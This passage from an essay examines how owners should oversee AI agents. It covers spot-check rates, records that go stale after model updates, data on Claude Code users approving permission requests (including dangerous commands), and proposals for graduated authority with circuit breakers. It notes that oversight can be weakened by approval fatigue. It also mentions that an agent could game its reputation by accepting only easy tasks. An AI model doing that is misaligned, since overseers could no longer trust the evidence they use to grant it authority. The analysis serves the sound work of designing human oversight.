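Checking one in five is about the best rate here. She should check more if the agent got worse more often, and could check fewer if its failures did less harm.

The arithmetic assumes that the person checking notices every failure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that people can miss most of them. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the owner's spot checks caught only 13.6 per cent of failures, the average wait at a success rate of 0.80 would be 368 requests instead of 50.

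Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to prefer a few careful checks to many hurried ones, although the study did not compare the two.

### When a record goes stale

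A track record covers only the version of the agent that produced it and the requests that version received. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest an agent after any change to its parts. When a system alters itself, they would treat each lasting change as a new version that has to qualify again. A refund agent that keeps notes on past cases might therefore need retesting even if nobody has updated it.

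A new model may reason differently about every kind of request, so all of the agent's past results become less informative. A new tool may leave the agent's existing skills intact but give it a new way to fail. If the owner lets it start issuing store credit, none of its 1,000 correct refunds was a case where it could have issued too much credit. A change in the mix of requests reduces the usefulness of past results the least, provided the owner has recorded results for each kind of request.

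Discarding an old record entirely is usually wasteful, since a new version tends to resemble the previous one. A simple compromise is to count each old result as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the agent has decided 194 of 200 requests correctly when its developer replaces the model. If the owner gives the old results full weight, her estimate is 195/202, or 0.965. If she counts each as a tenth of a new one, the record counts as 19.4 successes and 0.6 failures, and her estimate is 20.4/22, or 0.927.

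Both estimates are high enough to leave the agent unchecked, but a failure affects them very differently. With the discounted record, one failure lowers her estimate to 0.887, and she starts checking again. With the record at full weight, the new model could fail nine times in a row before her estimate fell below 0.925. The right discount is a matter of judgement, but she should discount the record more heavily for a new model than for a reworded instruction.

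When she knows about a change, she can also concentrate her checks right after it. Checking the first 20 decisions after an update leaves her a net 20 worse off if the agent is still at 0.95. If it has fallen to 0.80, she loses nothing by checking and has a good chance of discovering the drop at once. Random checks then mainly protect her against unannounced changes.

### How users extend autonomy

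Records from coding agents show what people do as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.)

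Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and would mean experienced users are still gathering evidence. But interruptions are not a random sample, because users interrupt when something looks wrong and will miss mistakes that look right. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

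The rise in automatic approval has other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start but only changed the setting later. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the rest at the outset.

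Anthropic also argues that current models could handle more autonomy than people give them. About 99.9 per cent of turns lasted less than 45 minutes, while METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Anthropic grants that the two measures are not directly comparable. The gap may also reflect sensible caution by users who need a much higher success rate.

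Knowledge of the work may matter more than time spent with the agent. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the agent took about five actions per message from novices at the task and about twelve per message from experts. Experts' sessions also ended in verified success about twice as often. Experts may delegate more because they can specify the task and recognise a bad result, which would justify the wider delegation. But an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

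Other evidence suggests that people do not adjust delegation closely to risk. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work. If developers followed thresholds like the owner's, the kind of work should matter a great deal, since a mistake in a test does much less harm than one in a live database. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These actions can do harm that never appears in the code, such as deleting data. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported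 their own behaviour.

Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. Developers seem to recognise that better limits can justify wider delegation even if the agent is no more competent.

### Adjusting authority automatically

Some designers want software to widen and narrow an agent's authority. *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions and feedback across sessions. The agent asks for less oversight on work where it has earned trust and more on unfamiliar work.

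The weak point of any such system is what it counts as evidence. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission requests. If they are as inattentive as the company's paid testers, who approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, an approval is only about 1.1 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one. A system that treated each approval as a success would soon grant the agent wide authority on almost no evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reach a similar conclusion from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. They warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue, and recommend that permission systems not treat it as a stable preference. They also want systems to distinguish a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. If the owner rejects one payment because the amount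 is wrong, the agent should not conclude that she never wants it to make payments.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed proposal in February 2026. They distinguish an agent's reputation, a public and verifiable history of its work, from the trust a delegator requires for a particular task. Under what they call graduated authority, an agent with little trust works under strict limits, such as a payment cap and mandatory oversight, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention.

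Permissions would follow the same principle. A trusted agent could hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, it would receive access only when needed and only until the task ended, with human approval where appropriate. An agent that passed part of its task to another could hand over only the permissions that part required. If its reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked suspicious, an automatic "circuit breaker" would cancel its permissions and any it had passed on. If a task failed, the system could reassign it automatically if it was reversible, but would have to stop or call a person if it was critical and irreversible.

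An agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so the paper suggests separate credentials for different skills instead of a single score. It also suggests waiting periods and slower reputation updates, because tasks might otherwise move back and forth between agents of similar quality whenever their scores changed slightly.

But the paper reports no experiment, and Tomašev and colleagues describe their additions to existing software protocols as illustrations. They give no figure for how far a reputation should fall before an agent loses its permissions, and that threshold is hard to set. If the owner's alarm of three failures in 20 checks were used as a circuit breaker, it would shut down an agent still succeeding 95 per cent of the time in about one of every 13 batches of checks. A less sensitive alarm would leave a worse agent at work for longer. Nobody has shown that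 a reputation earned in other shops predicts how an agent will do in this one, or that continual adjustment works better than a fixed payment cap and a weekly sample of decisions.
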